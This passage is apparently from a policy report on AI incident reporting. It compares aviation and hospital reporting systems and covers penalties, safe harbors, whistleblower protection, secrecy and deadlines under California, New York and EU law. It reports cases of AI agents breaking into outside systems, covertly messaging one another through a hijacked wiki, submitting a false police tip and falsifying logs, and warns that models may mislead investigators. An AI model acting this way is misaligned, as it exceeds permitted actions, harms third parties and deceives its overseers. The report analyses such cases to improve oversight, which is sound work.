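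The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services found a similar gap inside hospitals. Reviewers identified cases of harm in a national sample of patients discharged in October 2008 and covered by Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people. They then asked the hospitals for matching incident reports. According to *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, the hospitals' systems had captured about 14% of the events.

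The reasons 86% of events went unreported suggest a limit to what compulsion can do. According to hospital administrators, staff did not see 61% of all events as reportable. The other 25% were of a kind that staff commonly report but had not reported in that case. Even if a legal duty had led staff to report every event in this second group, the systems would have captured only 39% of events. Catching the rest would have required clearer definitions or staff who were better at recognizing harm. A later review, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, attributed many of the omissions it found to narrow definitions of harm. The improvement from 14% to about half is hard to interpret because the later review also counted events that hospitals had found through other kinds of surveillance.

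Reporting of wildlife strikes, mostly collisions with birds, is much better, though the sources disagree about how much. Wei and Heim cite wildlife expert Richard Dolbeer's estimate that 91% of strikes on commercial aircraft were reported to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Avionics Today's *FAA Wildlife Strike Report Sees Increased Reporting* (2015), describing what appears to be the same study, gives 47% for 2009 to 2013, up from 42% in the previous five years. The lower figure seems to include private flying, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Commercial aircraft accounted for 85% of reported strikes in 2024, according to the FAA's *Wildlife Strikes to Civil Aircraft in the United States, 1990–2024* (2025). At that share, both figures could be right only if private aircraft had more than half of all strikes and only about one in eight of those was reported.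 The 91% may instead refer to a narrower group, such as strikes that damaged the aircraft. For wildlife strikes as a whole, 47% is the safer figure.

Even that is about eight times the 6% implied by the median for drug reactions. Most people who report wildlife strikes do so voluntarily, although since 2012 air traffic staff have had to report every bird strike they learn of. A strike often leaves a carcass or a dent, so people recognize it, and the pilot is rarely to blame. Airport operations staff, whose work includes keeping wildlife away from runways, filed 63% of the reports in 2024, and pilots filed 18%. An AI agent's intrusion also leaves traces, but the company that finds them may be at fault. A chatbot's wrong diagnosis is harder to recognize, and nobody has the job of looking for it.

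### How aviation persuades people to report their own mistakes

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone aboard. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks before, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts how the crash led to the creation of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976.

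The FAA pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System, but NASA runs it. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others write to NASA about errors and hazards. The FAA can fine pilots or suspend their licenses, whereas NASA does not regulate aviation. Wei and Heim argue that this separation makes people more willing to admit mistakes. They add that regulators sometimes have a reason not to encourage reports, since a large number may reflect badly on them. The drawback is that NASA cannot correct a hazard itself and can only alert the FAA, an airport or another body that can.

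NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how staff protect a reporter's identity. The reporter's name and address are on a strip at the top of the report form. Two analysts screen each report within five working days and group it with any others about the same event. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clarify something, which would be impossible if reports were anonymous. Staff then return the strip to the reporter as proof of filing and remove all identifying details from the account. After the edited version enters a public database, they destroy the original.

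A pilot who the FAA finds has broken a rule can use the returned strip to avoid a fine or suspension. The pilot must prove that a report went to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot became aware of it or should have. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the FAA must not have found the same person in violation during the previous five years. The policy excludes crimes, accidents and cases that reveal a lack of competence. It waives only the punishment, so the FAA may still make a formal finding against the pilot.

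The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days. It received 106,087 in 2023 and now generally receives more than 10,000 a month. Airline and air taxi pilots filed just over half of the reports in February 2026. NASA has issued more than 8,150 safety alerts from over 2.3 million reports, or roughly one for every 280. The high volume shows that many professionals will describe their own mistakes when they trust the recipient and gain something by reporting, though it does not show what share of all errors they report.

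Other industries have struggled to copy this success. NASA runs a similar program for American railroads, but Wei and Heim note that only 23 of 800 railroad companies took part and that some withdrew because they thought it ineffective. They doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI, where competition discourages openness and there are few labor unions, which help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programs.

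An AI version would be harder for two further reasons. The FAA can give pilots a strong incentive to report by promising not to suspend their licenses. AI engineers need no government license, so a regulator would have to offer them something else, such as protection from being fired. Anonymity would also be harder to preserve. Any of thousands of pilots could have written an edited account of a confusing runway sign, but an account of an unreleased model breaking out of a hacking test could have come from only a few companies, and colleagues might guess who wrote it.

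### Combining duties with open channels

Aviation also relies on mandatory reports. Airlines must report certain accidents and collisions to the FAA, and pilots and air traffic controllers must report near midair collisions. The voluntary system adds reports of smaller errors and confusing procedures that no list of mandatory events would include.

The main American proposals for AI use a similar mixture. The hybrid plan that Dixon and Frase wrote for CSET, the Georgetown research center, combines mandatory, voluntary and public reporting. They argue for all three partly because voluntary reporting in health care missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. They also observe that the US government has moved from voluntary cybersecurity standards toward mandates. A single authority would set minimum requirements for every report, and other agencies and private organizations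 would adapt them to their own fields. For example, the FDA could ask about the patient and a transport agency about the road, while both recorded the AI system and the harm in the same way. An independent board would investigate the causes of the most significant events.

Gailmard and colleagues propose that core AI developers be required to report a narrow set of severe events, because developers understand their own systems best. Companies that build on the models and people who use them could report voluntarily, as could anyone who knew of a less serious event. One precedent is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. It requires covered organizations in 16 sectors, including energy and finance, to report significant cyber incidents within 72 hours, and lets anyone else report voluntarily. The rule needed to put the mandate into effect was still not final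 when Gailmard and colleagues wrote in 2025.

If only core developers must report, a regulator can keep track of a few large companies, but deployers see failures that developers can't. The FDA's rules would require a hospital to report some failures of a diagnostic device, but a company that uses a general-purpose model to screen job applicants may have no comparable duty. Requiring every business that uses AI to report would be excessive. A reasonable compromise would require reports only from large deployers in fields where mistakes can seriously injure people, and only when they know that such an injury has occurred.

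Most reports may well be mandatory. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that device manufacturers file 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database under mandatory requirements. Voluntary reports can still reveal events that nobody else noticed. In a study of an emergency department, health care workers identified most of the new incidents, but patients, their families and the hospital's risk managers found others.

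### Do companies obey?

Hospitals often fail to make the reports that the law requires. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* followed 94 harm events that hospitals had already recorded in their own systems. The hospitals reported five of the 15 events (33%) that federal or state rules required them to report externally, and seven of the 79 (9%) that they could choose whether to report. The sample is very small, and the events with mandatory reporting were probably more serious, so the law may explain only part of the difference.

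Companies can evade reporting more easily when their duties are unclear. Wei and Heim describe how car manufacturers responded when the federal road safety regulator had not clearly said which defect documents they had to hand over. Some denied that a defect existed or answered questions in confusing language. One later recalled vehicles for the same fault the regulator had identified.

The RubyGems case has tested the EU's reporting duty for AI companies. OpenAI had filed no formal report on the case when the European Commission commented on it in September 2026. Earlier that month, according to Euractiv, independent security researchers had published evidence that OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The researchers alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for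 harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the alleged attempts.

The missing report doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the law. If the company's version is correct, there may have been no serious incident to report. The events also took place before the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August. Whether the duty covers testing is disputed. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the AI Act's exemption for testing before a product reaches the market probably covers even the Hugging Face breach. Because OpenAI did report that breach, Euractiv suggests that the company may interpret the duty narrowly and report only its most serious case.

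Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported a third case, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to message one another. Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported this to the AI Office. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* relays a Reuters report that a Commission spokesperson had confirmed a filing but would not say when it arrived. OpenAI may have reported the event months late, or one of the articles may be wrong. Outsiders could tell which if the Commission published the date of each report.

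The RubyGems case became public because of researchers who had no obligation to report anything, which strengthens the argument for letting anyone report, in addition to requiring some to. In the example of the developer with the flawed test environment, the fine had to exceed $20 million because the regulator had only a one in ten chance of discovering the omission. If outside researchers raised that chance to one in two, any fine above $4 million would be enough.

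Companies' preparations are also hard to check. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no published frameworks for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. OpenAI told the institute that it had internal response plans, and in September 2026 the company announced a new internal framework intended to speed up its reporting.

### Where Americans can report now

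The United States has several voluntary federal channels that could receive reports about AI, but it built them for other purposes. The FDA's MedWatch program accepts reports about drugs and medical devices from doctors and patients. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, accepts reports from any organization that has suffered a cyber incident. Researchers who find a software flaw can report it to the CERT Coordination Center, a federally funded group at Carnegie Mellon University that works with companies to fix flaws before they become public. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended a new center for sharing information about AI security threats among operators of critical infrastructure. Wei and Heim point out that the plan's recommendations on incidents mostly concern security rather than safety or people's rights.

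These channels suit two of the four example events. A doctor could tell MedWatch about the missed tumor, and a company whose systems an agent had entered could tell CISA. The chatbot's wrong diagnosis fits neither program well, because a general chatbot is not usually a medical device. The pathogen conversation is neither a cyber incident nor a medical product failure, so a developer that wanted to report it would have to approach an agency informally. The Frontier Model Forum describes informal briefings in which a developer tells an agency about a new capability or early results from its own red-teaming.

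In October 2026, after Anthropic revealed its model's visa applications, a White House task force demanded immediate disclosure. The demand covers at least some events that the state laws leave out, but its legal force is doubtful without a federal law aimed at developers of highly capable AI. Companies that want government contracts or goodwill have reason to comply anyway, while others may have little to lose by ignoring it. A later administration could also drop the demand without a vote in Congress.

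### Models that no developer can watch

All of these arrangements assume that the developer can see how people use its model. But the developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run a copy, and whoever runs it holds the records of what it does. If someone used such a model on a private computer to get help with a pathogen, the developer would have no log of it and so nothing to report.

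The Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University addressed this problem in a memo responding to New York's RAISE Act. In their summary of the memo, Matias and Zhang propose that incident reporting cover every organization involved in putting a model to use. For an agent built on an open-weight model, these might include the company that rents out the computers, the one that wrote the agent software and the business that gave the agent its task. People had already deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and half of the downloaded agents were designed to work in unconstrained environments.

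The lab would also change which systems the rules cover. It argues that the computing power used to train an agent is a poor guide to how dangerous it is, and that better criteria would include how independently it acts, where people use it and what tools it can control. A small model with access to a company's bank account might then fall under the rules, while a much larger one that only summarizes documents might not.

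Many organizations in the chain would be small, with no legal department and little reason to report. Matias and Zhang suggest infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper, common standards for reports and their analysis, and strong rules on conflicts of interest. They also warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its results, can encourage the model to mislead testers and incident investigators. There is no known reliable way to prevent this, so an investigator could not simply accept an agent's own account of what it did.

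Reporting along the chain would work best when an organization is running the model and someone else is affected. If an agent built on an open-weight model broke into another company, the victim could report the intrusion and the business running the agent would have the logs. The victim might not know which business that was, as Hugging Face did not in July. For the pathogen conversation on a private computer, only the user has a record, and the user has good reason to delete it. The developer could still report what its own tests showed about the model's knowledge of pathogens, but it would have to do so before publishing the weights, because it cannot recall the copies afterwards.

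## Penalties, legal protection and secrecy

A developer may be the only party that knows about an event it must report. It can report the event and accept the consequences, or stay silent and hope that nobody finds out. Lawmakers can influence that choice by raising the penalty for silence, making discovery more likely or protecting those who come forward. They also have to decide who may read the reports. Companies write more candidly when a report stays secret, but outsiders then cannot check it.

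### When silence costs less

The figures in this example are invented. A developer learns that its agent entered another company's systems and that the victim hasn't noticed. If the developer reports this, it expects $4 million in lawsuits, $3 million in lost business and $1 million in work to answer regulators' questions, $8 million in all. If it stays silent, it estimates a 10% chance of being found out and facing the same $8 million plus a $1 million penalty for failing to report. The expected cost of silence is 10% of $9 million, or $0.9 million, so silence looks far cheaper than reporting.

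In general, reporting is cheaper than staying silent when *R* < *p* × (*D* + *F*), where *R* is the cost of reporting, *p* is the chance of discovery, *D* is the cost of lawsuits, lost business and scrutiny after discovery, and *F* is the penalty for silence. (The earlier example of the flawed test environment left out *D*.) A safe harbor lowers *R* by protecting those who report promptly and honestly from some penalties or legal uses of the report. The table uses an assumed *R* of $2 million with a safe harbor.

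| Situation | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of discovery, $1 million penalty | $8 million | $0.9 million | Silence |
| The penalty rises to $80 million | $8 million | $8.8 million | Reporting |
| The chance of discovery rises to 90% | $8 million | $8.1 million | Reporting |
| A safe harbor, with nothing else changed | $2 million | $0.9 million | Silence |
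| A safe harbor and a 25% chance of discovery | $2 million | $2.25 million | Reporting |

Without a safe harbor, the penalty would have to exceed $72 million, or the chance of discovery 89%, for reporting to be cheaper than not reporting. With a safe harbor, a $1 million penalty is enough if the developer puts its chance of being caught at one in four. A safe harbor alone is not enough, because the developer would still pay $2 million to avoid an expected loss of $0.9 million.

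Real companies can't measure these quantities this precisely. Concealment may also anger customers and judges, so that discovery costs the company more than reporting would have. But even if that anger doubled *D* to $16 million, the expected cost of silence in the first row would rise only to $1.7 million.

### What the laws charge for silence

California's SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The penalty applies to "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no penalty under the act for ignoring it. The maximum penalty per violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just over the threshold, and a much smaller share for the biggest developers.

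The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, only for large developers. The version that first went to the governor allowed up to $30 million, according to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*. The final act gives private citizens no right to sue over violations, such as a missing report, though someone harmed by a model could still sue over the harm under other laws.

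The EU can impose much larger fines. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, a developer of general-purpose models that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million. A developer that expected a fine close to the maximum would report even if the chance of being caught not reporting were only 10%.

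Even a large penalty deters less when it is unclear which events must be reported. A developer that doesn't report an event can argue that it fell below the reporting threshold, and the Hugging Face breach showed that such an argument can be strong. If the developer thinks the argument has a 50% chance of succeeding, the expected penalty falls by half.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June that has not become law, would impose penalties of up to $2 million for each day of a continuing violation. In the invented example, the maximum penalty would pass $72 million in just over five weeks. A daily penalty can discourage late reporting, because a company that has hidden an event for months faces a huge penalty if it comes forward. The bill would require the government to consider good-faith efforts to comply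 when it sets the amount, which might allow smaller penalties for companies that report late.

### What a safe harbor can protect

A regulator can promise not to fine a company for the event it reports, much as the FAA waives penalties for pilots who report to NASA. This immunity doesn't protect the company from lawsuits and lost business, which made up $7 million of the $8 million in the example. It may also tempt a company to treat reporting as a way to escape penalties for carelessness, so a regulator would want to exclude deliberate and repeated violations. It should also exclude misleading reports, such as the incomplete account that the robotaxi company Cruise gave regulators of a 2023 crash.

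Barring the use of the report in court deals with lawsuits more directly. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to file incident reports if lawyers could not obtain them through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. The physicians were stating intentions, which people don't always act on. Legal protection also can't help when staff don't recognize an event as reportable, which was the larger problem in the hospital study.

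The federal bill contains a detailed version of this bar. In civil, criminal or administrative proceedings, nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it or demand it in discovery. The same protection would cover material the developer created solely to prepare the report. The developer would also keep trade secret protection and attorney-client privilege for anything it submitted.

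The bill would protect the report but not the conduct it describes. Liability for the underlying event remains if someone can establish it from information obtained independently of the report. For example, an intrusion victim who sues can't obtain the report, but can use their own network records, demand the developer's original logs and question the engineers under oath. Lawyers would probably dispute the meaning of "independently." If an investigator reads a report and then asks for exactly the right log, the developer can argue that the report led the investigator there.

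The distinction between report and conduct also only works if the logs still exist. Wei and Heim warn that firms afraid of lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records. If a court can't see the report and the developer has kept nothing else, the victim may have no case. The Institute for Law and AI, a research group, wants California to require developers to preserve evidence of an incident for five years, which would reduce this problem.

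Another clause in the federal bill is harder to justify in a system meant to inform regulators. It would bar federal, state and local governments from using the submitted information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty or to respond to or prevent risks to public safety or national security. The exception for preventing risks may be wide enough to allow new safety rules, but a developer could challenge any rule that drew on its own reports.

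When a report is confidential, the agency knows who sent it but does not make it public. This limits the damage to a company's reputation and makes lawsuits less likely, partly because the people harmed may never learn what happened. The agency can still act on the report, and a court may order its release unless the law forbids that. Anonymity hides the reporter's identity even from the agency. According to Wei and Heim, it can suit people who were not responsible for the incident, such as members of the public, but some fear exposure even in anonymous systems. Anonymity also rules out the follow-up calls that NASA's analysts make. A developer can hardly be anonymous, since the agency needs to know whose model failed.

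Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act bars the use of reports in court or promises leniency for the events reported. New York's new office must consider sending incident reports to the attorney general, who can sue the developer. According to act legal, the European Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. This protection is weak because the AI Office can still investigate the facts a report reveals.

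Bastians and Herbosch suggest that the AI Office go further without a change in the law. It could announce that it will treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and will focus on monitoring rather than punishing them. GovAI recommends that governments pilot safe harbors for candid, early reports. A pilot is a sensible way to begin because there is little evidence about how AI developers would respond.

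### Employees who report

Employees can make discovery much more likely. Suppose ten people know about the intrusion in the invented example, and each independently has a 3% chance of telling the authorities. The chance that at least one does is about 26%, which is enough to make reporting the cheaper choice once there is a safe harbor.

SB 53's special whistleblower protections apply to a "covered employee," meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains a test environment and notices that an agent has escaped may not qualify. The California Governor's Office (2025) described the law more broadly, as protecting whistleblowers who disclose significant health and safety risks from frontier models.

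The act protects covered employees who disclose information if they have reasonable cause to believe that it reveals a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They may take it to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. The list does not include journalists. Developers may not retaliate against these employees or use contracts to silence them. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to each person who uses it.

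In court, the employee has to show only that the disclosure probably contributed to a punishment such as dismissal. The developer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence," a demanding standard, that it would have imposed the same punishment without the disclosure. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

Other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law, but it protects reports of suspected violations of law, which leaves a gap when an event is dangerous but legal. If a software engineer outside the safety team told the attorney general about the pathogen conversation, which SB 53 does not make reportable, the engineer might have no suspected violation to report and therefore no protection.

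The RAISE Act has no clause protecting employees, but New York's general labor law provides much of the protection such a clause would. It protects workers, including independent contractors, who tell a public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. In these respects, it is broader than California's AI-specific law. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, points out that the EU also protects whistleblowers. The AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act, and that directive covers contractors and former staff.

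### Who may see the reports

California and New York both keep individual reports secret. Under California's SB 53, the state's public records law does not apply to incident reports, developers' assessments of the risks from internal use, or reports from covered employees. The legislature said that releasing these documents could endanger the public or interfere with officials' handling of an incident. But the exemption covers every report in full, even those that contain nothing dangerous.

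SB 53 has more precise rules for redactions in the safety documents that developers must publish. A developer may remove trade secrets or security-sensitive details, but it must generally describe what kind of material it removed and why, and it must keep the full version for five years. Legislators could have applied a similar rule to incident reports.

The New York State Legislature also exempted incident reports from the state's public records law, and the exemption still applies after a report passes to another agency. Both states will publish anonymized, aggregated information once a year, California from January 2027 and New York from January 2028. New York's annual report must also include anything else the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, and the office can consider new rules on publishing information after an incident. New York could therefore publish considerably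 more than California.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires regulators to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information they obtain. The Act doesn't exempt incident reports as a class from the EU's rules on public access to documents. Those rules let the Commission withhold material if releasing it would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

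The main argument for secrecy is that people learn more from candid reports. Hoefer observes that such a report may set out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew at the time. These details would help people prevent the next incident, but they would also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. This conflict helps explain why, as Wei and Heim found, few systems serve both learning and accountability. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) nevertheless gives reporting on high-risk AI both goals, and the Commission added a third, building public trust, when it announced the draft.

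Critics reply that keeping reports secret protects companies from fair criticism as well as unfair lawsuits. Customers can't avoid a product whose failures they don't know about, and nobody outside the agency can tell whether a company's account is accurate or whether officials acted on it. Wei and Heim describe manufacturers in other industries that used court orders and confidential settlements to keep product defects from the public. Private exchanges between AI companies raise a similar concern. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found it unclear how members of the Frontier Model Forum were carrying out their information-sharing agreement.

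Each side needs different information, so a regulator can partly meet both demands. For example, a regulator might receive a report that Company A's agent escaped on March 3 through a flaw in a popular testing tool and entered a hospital's network. If the regulator publishes the full report, the hospital can check the account and the tool's users can look for the flaw, but so can attackers. If it removes the company's name, other developers still learn the lesson, but the public can't tell whether Company A has had five such escapes. If it removes the description of the flaw but keeps the name and date, the public can hold Company A to account, but other developers learn little.

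An aggregate summary would record the same event only as one intrusion. Such counts might show a trend if there were hundreds of reports a year, but they would show almost nothing with only three.

The Institute for Law and AI criticizes California for giving the public only aggregated information once a year. It also points out that SB 53 doesn't let the state share incident reports with other developers exposed to the same failure. The institute would allow the Office of Emergency Services to send those developers confidential alerts and to publish anonymized findings promptly, as well as once a year. The office could go further and publish a full account once developers had fixed the flaw. The delay would address the danger from attackers, but developers would still fear lawsuits unless the law barred the use of the report in court.

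### Reports that could spread the hazard

Some reports are dangerous to circulate even with the company's name removed. A developer that reports the pathogen conversation might attach the transcript, which contains the help that the model should not have given. A report on an unpatched software flaw could show readers how to exploit it.

One answer is to give different recipients different information. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that only government bodies receive details of how developers train and deploy their models. Government bodies, participating developers and independent experts would all receive information about risks, harms and safeguards. Government bodies and experts would need to be able to keep sensitive material secure, and developers would have to contribute information to receive any. This reciprocity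 rewards participation, but in an emergency it could leave a small developer exposed to a flaw that its larger rivals had already fixed.

The proposal separates information mainly by commercial sensitivity, and Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap. Information about the pathogen conversation would need to be separated by how dangerous it is. A few government biosecurity specialists could examine the transcript. Other developers would need to know how the user got past the model's safeguards so that they could test their own models, but they wouldn't need the biological content. The public could learn which company's model had given dangerous help and whether the company had corrected the fault. The developer could also keep the transcript on its own secure systems until a specialist asked to see it, so that the agency did not accumulate dangerous material that could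 be stolen.

SB 53 provides only part of this protection. The Office of Emergency Services must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, but only for reports related to a developer's internal use of its models. If a developer chose to report a conversation with a public chatbot, the act would not set the same explicit limit on which officials could read it.

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement restricts who receives information and how companies use it. Members may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing models, improving safeguards and finding weaknesses in their own systems. An agency could attach similar terms to its confidential alerts, which would give developers less reason to fear that rivals would use their reports to copy a capability.

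Some information becomes safer to publish over time. Once users have installed a patch for a software flaw, publishing the details does little harm and may help others avoid the same mistake. Wei and Heim note that AI safety failures are probabilistic and harder to fix within the model, so a trick for getting past a model's safeguards may keep working long after the first report. Instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous may never become safe to publish.

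## Deadlines and the contents of a report

A developer usually knows least about an event on the day it discovers it, so a report that is due sooner can contain less. Lawmakers have set deadlines that range from 24 hours to 15 days, and they differ on when the reporting period begins.

### What starts the clock

A deadline could run from the event, from its discovery, or from the point when someone has reason to believe that an AI system caused it. None of the main AI laws sets a deadline that runs from the event, since a company can't report something it doesn't know about. The table compares California's law, reproduced in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025); the RAISE Act's reporting rules, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026); the European Commission's *Article 73*; and the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models.

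| Rule | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 15 days | The developer discovers the critical safety incident |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has |
| Both state laws, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers that risk |
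| Article 73, EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of EU law; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious incidents | The developer or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident |
| EU Code of Practice (general-purpose models) | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious harm | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved |

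New York's deadline is a fifth as long as California's, but the difference in wording may matter more. California's SB 53 doesn't define "discovering". Suppose an engineer finds on June 1 that an agent has falsified its logs, and the company's lawyers agree on July 10 that this was a critical safety incident. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident on July 10 and had until July 25 to report it. In New York, if the facts known on June 1 already supported a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, the report would be due on June 4.

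The 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents, so it would not require a developer to call the police if the developer found that its model had just helped a user with a dangerous pathogen and the user seemed ready to act, though the developer would have good reason to call.

Under Article 73, a developer must report as soon as it has established a link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than the limits in the table. After a death, a suspected link is enough to require a report. The time limit can also run from when a deployer becomes aware of the incident, which may leave the developer little time. If an employer realizes on March 1 that a hiring system has been illegally rejecting women, and tells the developer on March 12, the developer may have only four days to report.

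The AI Act sets no deadline in days for general-purpose models. Article 55, as quoted by act legal, requires developers to report "without undue delay". The figures in the table bind only developers that have signed the code.

A federal rule could eventually replace both state deadlines. The White House task force has put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for developers to report to federal officials, according to Hoefer. Each state may accept compliance with a federal standard that is at least substantially equivalent to its own. New York would still require a copy of each report. California's law, as CounselStack reproduces it, contains no such requirement, so the state might not receive the reports.

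### Eighty-one days in Philadelphia

At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about a real unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model's task was to generate and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting "anything destructive", but they did not prohibit submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) points out that the page contained no description of a suspect.

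The police system marked the tip as spam, so it never reached the homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered it on September 28, told the police on October 7 and published an account two days later. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" it unacceptable.

That complaint combines two delays. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to tell the police, 81 days in all. No state or EU law required a report. If one had, a deadline of 72 hours from discovery would have saved six days, and a 15-day deadline would have saved none. Even if Anthropic had called the police as soon as it found the tip, they would have heard about it 72 days late.

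Only better monitoring could have shortened those 72 days. Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Someone might have noticed the tip the same night if an automatic alert had gone out whenever a model under test sent a form to an outside website. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

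A deadline that starts when a developer discovers an event can discourage monitoring, because the developer can avoid starting it by not reading its logs. Lawmakers could instead start the deadline when the developer *should* have discovered the event, as the FAA does when it decides whether a pilot reported a mistake in time. A court would then need a standard for reasonable monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues found no standardized monitoring requirements for AI, so regulators would have to write those first.

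The other nine days are harder to judge. Anthropic was also reviewing other cases, some of which involved government websites, and it may have wanted to check the facts before contacting anyone. But it could presumably see from the log when the model had sent the tip and what it had written, which was enough for a short warning. Only the police could check whether detectives had acted on the tip, so an early call would have helped Anthropic complete its account.

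Most of the deadlines in the table would not have required that call. They govern reports to regulators, who might take days to pass them on. A law could set a separate deadline for telling the people or organizations affected.

### A quick notice and a slower explanation

Finding a cause can take much longer, as it did after the earlier break-ins by Anthropic's models. On July 30, the company disclosed that its models had entered the real systems of three organizations during tests. On September 9, 41 days later, it published an assessment of why they had done so. Anthropic identified two recurring problems: Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. METR had also agreed to investigate independently, for an initial period of eight weeks.

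A regulator that required a full explanation would have waited at least six weeks to hear about the break-ins. But if it had demanded a cause within 72 hours, it might have received a guess, and other developers might have spent those six weeks fixing the wrong thing. A short deadline also takes time from the engineers trying to contain the event, who are often the only people who can describe it.

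Regulators usually ask for a short first notice, then updates, then a final report. Signatories of the EU code must update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The EU uses a similar sequence for cybersecurity. Since September 11, 2026, makers of digital products have had to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report later.

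The AI laws have looser requirements for follow-up. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report but sets no deadline for the complete one. California and New York let developers amend a report when they learn more but don't require them to. A developer could therefore send California three accurate sentences on day 15 and never explain what caused the event. Requiring a final report would close this gap, even if the developer sometimes had to say that the cause was still unknown.

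### The fields of a report

California and New York specify the same four items for a report: the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes a secure portal through which developers and the public can file reports in California. The short list suits a first notice, but neither law expressly requires the name of the model, the harm, the suspected cause or the remedy. Without the model's name, an agency may not notice that two reports concern the same model.

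Other templates are far more detailed. In a 2025 CSET follow-up to their hybrid reporting plan, Dixon and Frase list these components: the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organizations affected, and the circumstances. The OECD's common reporting framework has 29 criteria, which also cover the economic setting, the data and the system's task.

The EU has two templates for incident reports. According to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*, the one for high-risk systems is a draft from September 2025 with five sections, starting with administrative information and details of the system. The law firm A&O Shearman notes that the Commission wants its approach to match the OECD's, and that the accompanying draft guidance does not cover general-purpose models. Those models have their own template, published on November 4, 2025,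 which Digital Policy Alert describes as following the Code of Practice. A report under the code should include the chain of events, the model involved, the harm, the response and an analysis of the root cause. It should also include any patterns in the developer's monitoring data that may be connected to the incident, including near misses.

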